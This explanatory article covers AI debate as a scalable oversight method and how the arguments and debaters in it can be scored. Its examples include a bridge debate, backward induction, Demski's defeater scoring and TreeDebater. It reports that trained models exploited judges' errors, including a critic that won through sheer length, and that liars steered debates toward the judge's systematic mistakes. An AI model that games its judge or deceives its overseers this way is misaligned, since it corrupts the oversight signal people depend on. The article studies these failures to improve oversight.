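# Scoring arguments and debaters in AI debate

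## How an AI debate works and why its parts are scored

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge decides who wins. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually a weaker one. Developers can use the decision to choose between answers, or as the reward in training, so that the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors.

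Older ways of training an AI system require a person who can either do the task or recognise a good result. For a long proof or a large piece of software, there may be no such person. A second system could point out flaws in the first one's answer, but those criticisms may also be hard to judge, and may be wrong themselves. Debate lets the systems keep responding to each other's criticisms until they reach a point the judge can settle.

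### The protocol

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, or utterances, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer whoever said "the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a theoretical paper from 2023, formalizes this. The first debater's expected payoff is the probability P[V(x, a, b) = 1], where x is the question, a and b are the two debaters' contributions, and V is the verdict, which equals 1 if the first debater wins. The second debater's expected payoff is 1 − P[V(x, a, b) = 1]. These payoffs sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing the best way to play.

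Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii partway through, since that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. She could have said Bali at the start, because the original proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, even the same one. Many later experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so they can count how often the judge chooses correctly.

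The hope for AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a judge who could never have worked out the answer may still be able to settle the last small point in dispute, and a debater in training does best by making claims that its opponent can't refute. Similarly, an amateur Go player can watch two professionals play and tell who won by counting the score at the end.

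Whether the claim holds for a particular judge has to be tested by experiment. In the first experiment, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to commit to one false label in advance, and on 74.4% if not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, most of them practised debaters, argued about a short story that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage.

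More recent results are better for human judges than for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technical developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results were less predictable when weaker language models judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that may be chance (p = .068). In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic improved a weaker judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising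 them. The benefit of debate therefore depends a good deal on what the judge does with each utterance, which can't be seen from a count of correct verdicts.

### The argument tree and the game tree

"Debate tree" can mean either an argument tree or a game tree. The argument tree contains the utterances the debaters made, with a link from each one to the utterance it attacks or supports. If the links form loops, it is an argument graph. Anyone with a transcript can draw the argument tree, though people may disagree about some of the links. The game tree contains every way the debate could go, with a judge's verdict at the end of each branch. Nobody could write out the game tree for a debate in ordinary language.

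The argument tree of the holiday debate is a single line of four utterances. Its game tree also includes everything else that either debater could have said, such as points about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, or an unwise switch by Alice to Hawaii. A debate follows one path through the game tree. Irving and colleagues argue that this path can be evidence about the whole tree if strong debaters chose it, because each would have steered towards a winning branch if there had been one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how close the debaters come to optimal play.

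Michael and colleagues reviewed their judges' mistakes in debates between people and found that in 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. The winning reply was in the game tree but never reached the argument tree, so a method that scores only what the debaters said cannot take it into account.

### The bridge debate

A very small example raises most of the difficulties in scoring. Debater A argues that a bridge is safe to reopen, and debater B argues that it is not. A opens with argument a1. B attacks a1 with two arguments, b1 and b2, and A then attacks b1 with a2.

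```
a1 (A): "it passed the May load test"
 |
 +-- b1 (B), attacks a1: "the test used half the design load"
 |    |
 |    +-- a2 (A), attacks b1: "the report records the full design load"
 |
 +-- b2 (B), attacks a1: "the test came before the June flood"
```

The two objections work differently. Utterances b1 and a2 contradict each other, so at least one is false, and checking the report might show which. Utterance b2 is consistent with a1. The bridge may well have passed its test in May, but B argues that this is poor evidence about a bridge that has since stood in a flood. A has not replied to b2, but may have had a good reply, such as an inspection in July. That reply would be in the game tree but not in the tree drawn above.

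The convention for judging matters too. Judges of competitive debates between people penalise a speaker who leaves an objection standing, and A has left one. Irving and colleagues instead want their judge to require only that a debater expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Both debaters can claim to have done this, A against b1 and B against a1 (using b2), so it is unclear who is ahead and by how much.

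Anyone who wants to answer with a number has two problems to solve. The scoring problem is to give each utterance a strength, which involves deciding what the strength measures and how an attack on one utterance changes the strength of others. If a2 refutes b1, for instance, a1 should presumably regain some of the strength it lost to b1. The attribution problem is to turn the strengths of the four utterances into a score for A and a score for B. This problem remains even if everyone agrees on the strengths. If b1 is worthless and b2 is excellent, it is not obvious whether B should lose points for the bad objection or only gain points for the good one.

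### What a bare verdict leaves out

Asking the judge only who won would avoid both problems, but the verdict wouldn't show which arguments decided it. If the judge of the bridge debate finds for B, the judge may have thought b2 decisive, or may have believed b1 and overlooked a2. Verdicts on complete debates could not show Elasky and colleagues what the rebuttals contributed in their debates, so they ran versions without rebuttals. The judges did about as well, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

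This matters most when the verdict is also the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker judge votes eight times on each debate. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and format, a whole debate is therefore reduced to one of nine possible numbers. In a longer variant, the solver also answers the critique, and this rebuttal receives the same reward as the original solution, even if the solution is sound and the rebuttal is foolish.

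Researchers who train systems on other many-step tasks call this difficulty credit assignment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) notes that a reward given only at the end tends to give the last step too much credit or the important earlier steps too little. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotionally difficult conversations, notes the same problem in dialogue, where one conversation can contain both helpful and harmful turns.

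Rewards for whole debates carry little information, but they can still be useful for training. Using only these rewards, the debate-trained solver of Kenton and colleagues reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on unseen problems, against 72.6% for a solver trained on the judge's opinion without a critic. More importantly, the debate-trained solver stayed accurate as training continued, while the other learned to exploit the judge's errors and got worse. Scoring individual utterances might teach more per debate, but the argument for it is so far theoretical, and these results do not test it.

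Grading the result of a debate gives somewhat more information than recording a win or loss, and it doesn't require scoring individual utterances. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble on a misleading statement, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving the negative of it, so that gambles which are bad on average lower a debater's expected score. Michael and colleagues score each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 70% for A, then A scores −0.51 and B scores −1.74. Their judges also state a probability on each of their turns, which shows roughly when their opinion changed, though both debaters have spoken by then. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in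 *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, also want a measure that registers small improvements in a debater's position, and they get it by rating each utterance.

Scoring the parts of a debate also helps with auditing, which means checking afterwards whether the judge decided for good reasons. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Judged by the verdicts alone, this critic looks very good. The researchers capped critiques at 150 words, which worked but kept the critic from explaining itself fully. With a score for each objection, someone could have identified which one had earned the win and checked it.

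### Judging the whole and judging the parts

A holistic judgment is a verdict or ranking that the judge gives after reading the entire debate. A local judgment concerns one utterance or one pair of utterances, such as how strongly b2 attacks a1. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRASP* that results should be built from local judgments, because holistic ones collapse a debate into "a single opaque score" and differ too much from judge to judge. In one debate on police searches, which they chose as an illustration, five language models ranked the arguments after reading everything and placed the same argument 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th.

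Irving and colleagues, however, had earlier worried about judging moves in isolation. They considered a version of debate in which the judge picks a winner at every step, so that no debater has to defend a falsehood from an earlier step. The difficulty is that an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but can hardly tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Judging whether b2 was a good move may likewise be harder than naming the winner, because it depends on b2's effect on the entire debate. This worry applies less to the kind of question Misra and colleagues put to their judges, such as whether b2 attacks a1, which requires reading only the two sentences. In a debate of a hundred statements, that may be the only kind of question a human judge can answer with any confidence. A formula then combines the answers, based on its designer's view of how arguments bear on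 one another.

Judge consistency is a family of conditions, including transitivity, order invariance and repeatability, under which it makes sense to combine a judge's scores. Suppose someone choosing between three flats prefers the first to the second because it is lighter, the second to the third because it is cheaper, and the third to the first because it is nearer to work. Each preference is reasonable, but no ranking of the flats agrees with all three, so the preferences are not transitive. The same person might also favour whichever flat they visited last, which violates order invariance, or give the same flat different marks on Monday and Thursday, which violates repeatability. We could still average their marks, but we would learn very little about the flats from the average. Judges of debates can be inconsistent in all these ways.

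## What the strength of an argument can mean

Before we can check whether a judge scores arguments consistently, we have to decide what the scores should measure. Suppose three judges rate b2 in the bridge debate ("the test came before the June flood"). One reports how far it changed her mind, another whether A ever answered it, and the third how likely it is that the flood came after the test. All three have rated b2's strength, but they have measured different things, and an utterance can score very high on one measure and very low on another.

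### Four notions of strength

The persuasive effect of an utterance is the probability that the judge gives to the speaker's side after hearing it, minus the probability before. If b2 raises a judge's estimate of the chance that the bridge is unsafe from 40% to 65%, its effect is 25 percentage points. The effect depends on the judge and the moment. For example, b2 would not change the estimate of an engineer who had already thought of the flood.

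Structural robustness is how well an utterance survives the attacks the debaters actually made on it. It depends only on the argument tree and a rule for interpreting it. *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* (Prakken, 2024) sets out a standard rule with three labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. An argument with no attackers is therefore in. In the bridge debate, a2 and b2 are in. Utterance b1 is out because a2 attacks it, and a1 is out because b2 attacks it, even though A has rebutted b1.

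Game value is the probability that the speaker's side wins if the debate continues from the position the utterance has created. It is defined only once we specify who is debating, since perfect debaters and the actual ones may finish the same debate differently. After the last utterance, the game value is the probability that the judge finds for the speaker. Prakken's dialectical strength is a related measure. It depends on how many ways an opponent still has to attack the argument successfully with new arguments, whereas structural robustness depends only on attacks already made.

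The probability of being true is how likely an utterance's claim is to be true, on the best evidence available. It doesn't depend on the judge or the opponent, but it applies only to statements, and an argument also contains a step from a statement to a conclusion. Prakken, in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, complains that many scoring methods leave it unclear whether they are scoring statements or arguments. Utterance a1 can mean just that the bridge passed its test, or that it passed and is therefore safe. B's point about the flood attacks only the step from passing the test to being safe, so the statement might remain 95% likely to be true while its support for reopening the bridge falls to almost nothing.

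### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Argumentation theorists use an older division that goes back to Aristotle. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the field and groups its criteria under three headings. Logical quality is cogency, which means that the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to draw it. Rhetorical quality is effectiveness in persuading the audience. Dialectical quality is reasonableness, or how far the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting foreseeable objections. The paper leaves "strength" out of its scheme because the term's definition is unclear. Some theorists call an argument strong if it persuades people, and others if it ought to persuade them.

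Rhetorical quality is close to persuasive effect, but the other categories correspond less closely. Prakken treats an argument's standing among the arguments already made as part of its logical strength. He uses "dialectical" for how well the argument is defended in a discussion, or how open to challenge it remains. His division therefore separates structural robustness from something near game value, while Wachsmuth and colleagues put both under reasonableness.

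Their scheme has no exact counterpart to probability of being true. A premise is acceptable if it is "rationally worthy of being believed", a condition that theorists adopted because truth is often unclear. A false premise can meet this condition if the evidence is misleading. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that research on argument quality has moved too far in this direction, with dialectical considerations displacing the logical notions of validity and soundness. The difference between acceptability and truth matters to someone overseeing an AI system, because a debater may know that a premise is false when the judge has good reason to believe it.

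### Five hard cases

Suppose first that the test report does record the full design load, as a2 claims, but the judge suspects A of making it up. Then a2 is true but has no persuasive effect. It is still labelled "in" under the labelling rule, because B has not attacked it and the judge's disbelief is not part of the argument tree. Its game value depends on what A can do next. If A can show the judge the relevant page of the report, a2 may decide the debate.

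In the opposite case, a false point goes unanswered. Suppose the flood came in April, before the test, so b2 is false, but A doesn't notice. Utterance b2 is still in, a1 is out, and a judge who takes silence for agreement moves towards B. Of the four measures, only probability of being true is sure to reflect the mistake. Game value might also reflect it, if A still has a turn and tends to check dates.

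Now suppose B adds that the bridge cost twice its budget. This is true and A doesn't dispute it, so the utterance scores well on truth and robustness, and it may well turn a taxpayer against A. But it has no bearing on safety. A method that scores only utterances can't record this fault, because the fault is in how the utterance relates to the question. Game value won't reliably expose the irrelevance either, because irrelevant remarks can help a debater win if they sway the judge.

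A rebuttal that is itself rebutted raises a different problem. Under the labelling rule, a2 removes b1 completely, and if b2 had never been made, a1 would be as good as if nobody had attacked it. People seem to be less forgiving. In experiments by Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, participants accepted an argument again once its attacker had been defeated, but with less confidence than before the attack. (They may have read the examples differently from the experimenters, so the finding is open to other explanations.)

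The rule's result also depends heavily on how someone draws the arrows. Since b1 and a2 contradict each other, each could count as attacking the other, but the bridge tree has only the arrow from a2 to b1 because a2 came second. Drawing only the later argument's attack means that whoever speaks last wins the exchange. If the tree had both arrows, the rule would allow b1 to be in and a2 out, the reverse, or both to be undecided.

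The hardest case is a long argument whose flaw no debater can locate. Suppose A presents a 100-step calculation that concludes the bridge can carry traffic. B has seen cracks in the deck and is sure the result is wrong, but can't find the error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yet B will probably lose a dispute over any single step, so the calculation looks robust and is likely to impress the judge.

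Prakken suggests that an argument may be dialectically weaker the more parts it has that an opponent could attack, which is why officials often justify their decisions as briefly as they can. By that standard the long calculation rightly counts as weak, but B still doesn't know which step to attack. The game value depends on how good the debaters are. If they were perfect, B would win because the flaw would be found, but with the debaters we have, A wins.

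### How well people agree about a single argument

In tests by Wachsmuth and colleagues, people who rated arguments one at a time often disagreed, so an overseer may not be able to simply ask people how strong each argument is. In a pilot, seven of the researchers rated 20 online comments on the 15 dimensions of their own scheme. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They then rewrote the guidelines and had three people rate 304 short arguments from a debating website as low, medium or high. Even for the two raters who agreed most, α was only 0.51 on overall quality, 0.44 on cogency and 0.26 on emotional appeal.

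At least two of the three raters gave the same score between 87.5% and 98% of the time, depending on the dimension, but three people choosing among three scores at random would do so 78% of the time.

The most relevant dimension for AI debate is whether an argument answers the objections to it, and agreement on this was among the lowest, at 0.27. Few of the arguments contained any rebuttal, so about three quarters got the bottom score and only one got the top score. When scores vary so little, even a few disagreements can lower α sharply. In a follow-up, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), 102 crowd workers rated the same arguments, with ten ratings for each. The crowd's average agreed with the experts' average fairly well on overall quality (0.43) but worse than chance on answering objections (−0.17).

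Comparing two arguments is usually easier than marking one. The follow-up also used 736 pairs for which other crowd workers had chosen the more convincing argument. Their choices tended to agree with the experts' marks for overall quality (rank correlation 0.64). It is less clear that raters can separate the different kinds of strength, since the experts' marks for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Good logic may persuade, or people who like an argument may mark it up on everything. Vague questions make the kinds of strength harder to separate. Prakken points out that twenty people evaluated the automatic debating system Debater by saying whether its speeches showed "a decent performance", and nobody knows which kind of strength they had in mind.

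### One set of debaters, two rankings

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, avoided this problem by taking their two measures from different sources. They staged 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems. The AI systems were built from three language models, each in three versions: the plain model, a pipeline in which several copies draft and select sentences, and the same pipeline with a database of political arguments. Software called PERSUASIO ran the debates under formal rules and kept a list of what each side had committed to. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or 30 minutes when a human took part, the debate was a draw.

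For the second ranking, crowd workers read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and said which of two speakers on the same political side was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 comparisons, which included six for every possible pair of debaters. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a rating for each debater from wins and losses.

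The AI systems took the first nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the formal ranking they were spread between 2nd and 14th:

| Model | Plain: crowd / formal | Pipeline: crowd / formal | Pipeline and database: crowd / formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 / 4 | 5 / 11 | 1 / 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 / 12 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 / 2 | 7 / 8 | 6 / 5 |

A student whom the crowd put 15th came first in the formal ranking, and the student whom the crowd put last came 10th. Of the 231 pairs of debaters, 88 were in opposite orders in the two rankings (a normalised distance of 0.381, where unrelated rankings would average 0.5). Debaters moved five and a half places on average, and α between the rankings was 0.410. Robinson and colleagues conclude that language models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well. The results support a milder version of this claim, since the AI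 systems' average place fell from 5th to 8th but was still ahead of the students' average of 14th. The clearest drop is for GPT-4o and Grok 3 with the database, which the crowd liked best but which finished in the middle of the formal ranking.

How much this tells us about logic depends on the formal ranking, which has a serious weakness because each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. Under these rules, a system can avoid losing by ignoring every good objection, while one that honestly admits a mistake loses at once. The formal ranking is therefore closer to a record of who won the game than to a test of valid reasoning. The crowd workers said which speaker seemed persuasive, but nobody measured whether they changed their minds, so their ranking doesn't quite measure persuasive effect. Neither ranking measures truth.

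The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers one topic, the models were already old in 2026, and Mistral Medium never debated a human. There are no confidence intervals or significance tests, so some of the difference between the rankings may be noise. The crowd saw excerpts while the formal result came from whole debates, which could make the rankings differ even if both measured the same skill. Agreement between individual crowd workers was low (α = 0.188). Left-leaning workers alone produced almost the same ranking as the whole crowd, but they supplied about half of its judgments, so some similarity is to be expected. Misra and colleagues, using a quite different method, also find only a weak link between an argument's structural sufficiency and how convincing it is.

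### Which notion an overseer needs

An overseer who must accept or reject an answer wants to know how likely it is to be true. Debate is for cases where the overseer can't estimate this directly, and the usual substitute is the game value under strong play. This substitute is reasonable when a capable opponent could find any flaw and show it to the judge. That condition fails for the 100-step calculation, so the overseer would do better to ask for a shorter argument or an independent check than to trust the winner.

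Game value is also the better measure for training, because it accounts for the opponent's replies. A reward for immediate persuasive effect would give full credit to a remark that impresses the judge but fails once the opponent answers it. Game value does, however, also reward flawed arguments if the judge can't detect the flaws. Structural robustness is more useful during a debate, because it shows which objections still stand. In the bridge debate, an overseer using it would give A another turn to answer b2 before asking for a verdict.

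When auditing a finished debate, it is best to use two of the measures and keep their scores separate. Persuasive effect shows which utterances moved the judge, and structural robustness shows which of those the other side did not successfully rebut. An auditor who can check only a few facts should begin with utterances that score high on both, because they can still be false. For example, b2 would score high on both even if the flood had come in April.

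## Strength as the value of a position in the game

A judge who can tell who won a finished debate may not know how much the opening argument was worth. Backward induction, a standard method in game theory, works out the argument's game value from the verdicts alone. We start with the verdicts at the ends of the game tree and work back one turn at a time to the opening, assuming that each debater always picks the continuation that is best for its own side.

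Suppose A has not yet spoken in the bridge debate and is choosing between two openings, the load test in May and an inspection in July. B has two possible replies to each. The number on each line is the judge's probability that A wins, once that debate is over:

```
A: "it passed the May load test"
 |-- B: "the test used half the design load"     0.8
 +-- B: "the test came before the June flood"    0.3

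A: "inspectors found no damage in July"
 |-- B: "the inspectors were in a hurry"         0.6
 +-- B: "the inspectors saw only the deck"       0.5
```

If B chose replies by tossing a coin, the openings would be equally good for A, since both average 0.55. But B wants A to lose, so B would answer the load test with the flood, which leaves A at 0.3, and would answer the inspection by saying that the inspectors saw only the deck, which leaves A at 0.5. Against a good opponent, A should therefore open with the inspection. If B finds the better reply with probability q, the load test is worth 0.8 − 0.5q to A and the inspection is worth 0.6 − 0.1q. These are equal at q = 0.5, so the inspection is the better opening against any opponent who chooses better than chance.

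For a longer debate, we repeat the calculation at every turn. If V(s) is the value to A of position s, then:

```
V(s) = the judge's probability that A wins,   if the debate is over
V(s) = the largest V among the next positions,  if A is to speak
V(s) = the smallest V among the next positions, if B is to speak
```

This also separates good moves from lucky ones. If A opens with the load test and B carelessly objects to the load, the judge ends at 0.8 for A. The opening is still worth only 0.3, and the other 0.5 comes from B's mistake.

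Game values are hard to compute because the tree is so large. With just ten possible utterances at each of ten turns, there are ten billion finished debates for the judge to score. People therefore reason about the tree in the abstract, build a small part of it, or sample a few paths through it.

### Optimal play and what it requires of the judge

Irving and colleagues take the abstract approach. If lying really is harder than refuting a lie, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone.) Their mathematical support for this replaces the human judge with a fast computer program H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. Every value in the game tree is then 1 or 0. "The largest value" becomes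 "there is a statement such that", written ∃, and "the smallest value" becomes "for every statement", written ∀. The first debater, Alice, can force a win exactly when

```
∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2 ... H(q, x0, x1, x2, ...) = 1
```

where Alice chooses x0, Bob chooses x1, and so on. Formulas of this kind can express any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. So for any such problem there is a fast judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer. ("Fast" and "moderate" both mean growing no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question.)

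Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't count them. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, but Alice can beat a good opponent only if her total was right.

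The judge in this example never makes a mistake and never jumps to conclusions. A human judge would have to accept large claims provisionally because nobody has challenged them, and give up a false belief when a debater refutes it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether we already agree with its conclusion. They also imagine a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge could still be good enough, but people may make more errors when they judge this way. The judge's opinion also has to settle, because if every new statement still reverses it at the end of the debate, the verdict depends on where the debate stopped. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

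Errors at the ends of the tree matter more under optimal play than under averaging, because a strong debater will steer towards them. The experiment with handwritten digits shows this. The game was small enough for the debaters to search, and before each move they tried 10,000 continuations, each ending in a verdict. The judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels, but when a liar chose half of the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because the liar could easily make a 5 look like an 8 or a 4 look like a 9. Carro and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical result from 2026 by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win, though a varied jury may reduce the risk.

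The order of speaking also changed the values. With six pixels and a liar who could change its story, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Making the liar commit to one false label narrowed the gap to 90.4% against 87.4%.

A winning strategy is of little use to an honest debater if it takes too long to compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore gives protocols with a stronger guarantee. A debater who defends a correct answer has a strategy that can be carried out within a limited computing time and wins with at least some fixed probability c, whatever the opponent does. Like the 0.3 and 0.5 above, c is a worst-case value, but it holds for the honest side even when the opponent has far more computing power.

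This applies most directly to questions that already look like games. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that we can view any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but that few problems come in that form. For other problems, we still need to explain why good play in the debate should lead to the truth.

### Arguments that stand unless something defeats them

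In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to do this without assuming such a reliable judge. A bad argument can mislead Demski's judge, but the judge will usually see what is wrong with it after hearing an explanation. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and assumes that every bad proposal has one. This is not enough by itself, since an AI system trained to attack proposals would also learn to produce clever objections to good ones. So Demski also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater, and so on at every level. An argument therefore stands unless a reply defeats it and that reply itself stands.

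This has the same form as the labelling rule Prakken describes, but Demski's assumption covers every reply the debaters could have made, not only the ones they made. If a sound inspection in July found no flood damage, A could have given a defeater for b2, and on Demski's view a1 may stand even though the labelling rule counts it as out.

Demski proposes scoring each turn to encourage debaters to use only good defeaters. The judge evaluates a new utterance as if nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous utterance, its speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. Debaters can concede at any time, and the debate stops with some probability p after each turn.

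This works only if the penalty is larger than the reward. Suppose a debater answers a true statement with a convincing lie, which the opponent will expose if the debate continues. The lie earns 1 point immediately and incurs the penalty with probability 1 − p. With a penalty of 1 point, lying always has a positive expected gain, 1 − (1 − p) = p. With a penalty of 2, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is less than a half. Conceding is then better than lying, and honesty is an equilibrium.

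Unfortunately, it may not be the only one. Perhaps every argument, good or bad, has some reply that fools the judge at first. A debater who expects such a reply has reason to concede early, even when it is right. Vojtěch Kovařík, whose earlier analysis of debate Demski discusses, warns that any departure from zero-sum payoffs may also discourage debaters from pointing out flaws in each other's arguments. If exposing a subtle error might confuse the judge, and both debaters lose points when that happens, saying nothing may be safer.

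After discussing the essay with Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that it gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. Shah would solve this by assuming that convincing dishonest replies eventually run out. Demski would rather assume only that they are harder to find during training. Either assumption might be true, but both are close to the original claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

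Another problem is circularity. To know that an argument stands, the judge must know that no good reply exists, but the judge sees only that the opponent didn't give one. As Shah points out, the judge has to take the answer to "what is the best defeater?" on faith. That is reasonable if the debaters have searched well and have nothing to gain by keeping quiet, but a large part of what an argument for debate should prove is that training produces such debaters. In the 100-step calculation, pointing out the wrong step would defeat the argument, so Demski's assumption holds, but B still loses.

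### TreeDebater's rehearsal tree

A debater needs numerical estimates of game values, even rough ones, to use them during a debate. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that gets these estimates by building a small part of the game tree in advance. TreeDebater competes in debates where it has an assigned side and tries to win over an audience.

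Before the debate, TreeDebater proposes several main claims for its side and builds a rehearsal tree for each. A language model writes possible counterarguments to the claim, then counterarguments to those, down to a fixed depth, so arguments two levels apart on a branch are on the same side. TreeDebater also builds trees for the claims it predicts the opponent will make.

Two scoring models then rate the arguments. The attack scorer r_a estimates how much an argument damages the one directly above it, and the support scorer r_s estimates how much it helps the one two levels above. Wang and colleagues made both by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on argument trees from the debating site Kialo, where people had labelled each argument's impact as high, medium or absent. The support scorer predicted these labels with 67% accuracy and the attack scorer with 72%.

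An argument's strength before any lookahead, f₀, depends on its level in the tree:

```
main claim:     f0(x) = r_s(x, the assigned side)
direct reply:   f0(x) = r_a(x, parent)
deeper levels:  f0(x) = half of [ r_a(x, parent) + r_s(x, grandparent) ]
```

Its strength with k steps of lookahead also takes account of the best reply:

```
fk(x) = f0(x) − γ × (the largest f(k−1) among the replies to x)
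```

The factor γ reduces the influence of later replies, since a debater may decide not to continue an exchange.

As an example, we can treat the four utterances of the bridge debate as a rehearsal tree and give them illustrative scores. Suppose a1 has a support score of 0.8, and b1 and b2 have attack scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose also that a2 has an attack score of 0.9 against b1 and a support score of 0.5 for a1, so that its f₀ is 0.7. With γ = 0.5, one step of lookahead gives a1 a strength of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. With two steps, a2 reduces b1 to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25, but b2 stays at 0.7 because it has no reply. The strength of a1 is therefore still 0.45, even though A has refuted b1. If A prepares an answer to b2 with a strength of 0.8, then b2 falls to 0.3 and a1 rises to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A can use this calculation to find the objection that matters most and work on it.

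Wang and colleagues call the formula "minimax-like", but it differs from backward induction in important ways. In backward induction only the verdicts at the ends of the tree count, while here every argument along the way contributes its own score. No judge evaluates a finished debate, so the result is not a probability of winning. The formula also doesn't allow a debater to stay silent. If the opponent's only reply has a strength of −0.1, because A has a strong answer to it, then a1 rises from 0.8 to 0.85, even though the opponent could choose not to make that reply. And because the scorers are often wrong, the reply with the highest score will tend to be one they overrated, which makes some claims look weaker than they are.

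During the debate, TreeDebater keeps a second argument tree, the debate flow tree, which records what both sides have said. It uses this tree to list its possible next actions: propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack one of the opponent's claims or rebut an attack. For each action, it searches the rehearsal trees for a similar claim and retrieves the prepared arguments and their strengths. The number of steps k is the number of rounds left, so the side that opens the debate looks three steps ahead. A language model writes the speech from all of this material, but it doesn't have to follow the strengths. TreeDebater then revises the draft using criticism from a simulated audience and a text-to-speech model that checks whether the speech fits the time limit.

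Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which several language-model agents prepare a speech together. In one test, people heard part of a debate and then compared the two systems' versions of the next speech. In another, they listened to whole debates between the systems and gave their opinion on the motion before and after.

| Measure | Language model | TreeDebater | Agent4Debate |
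|---|---|---|---|
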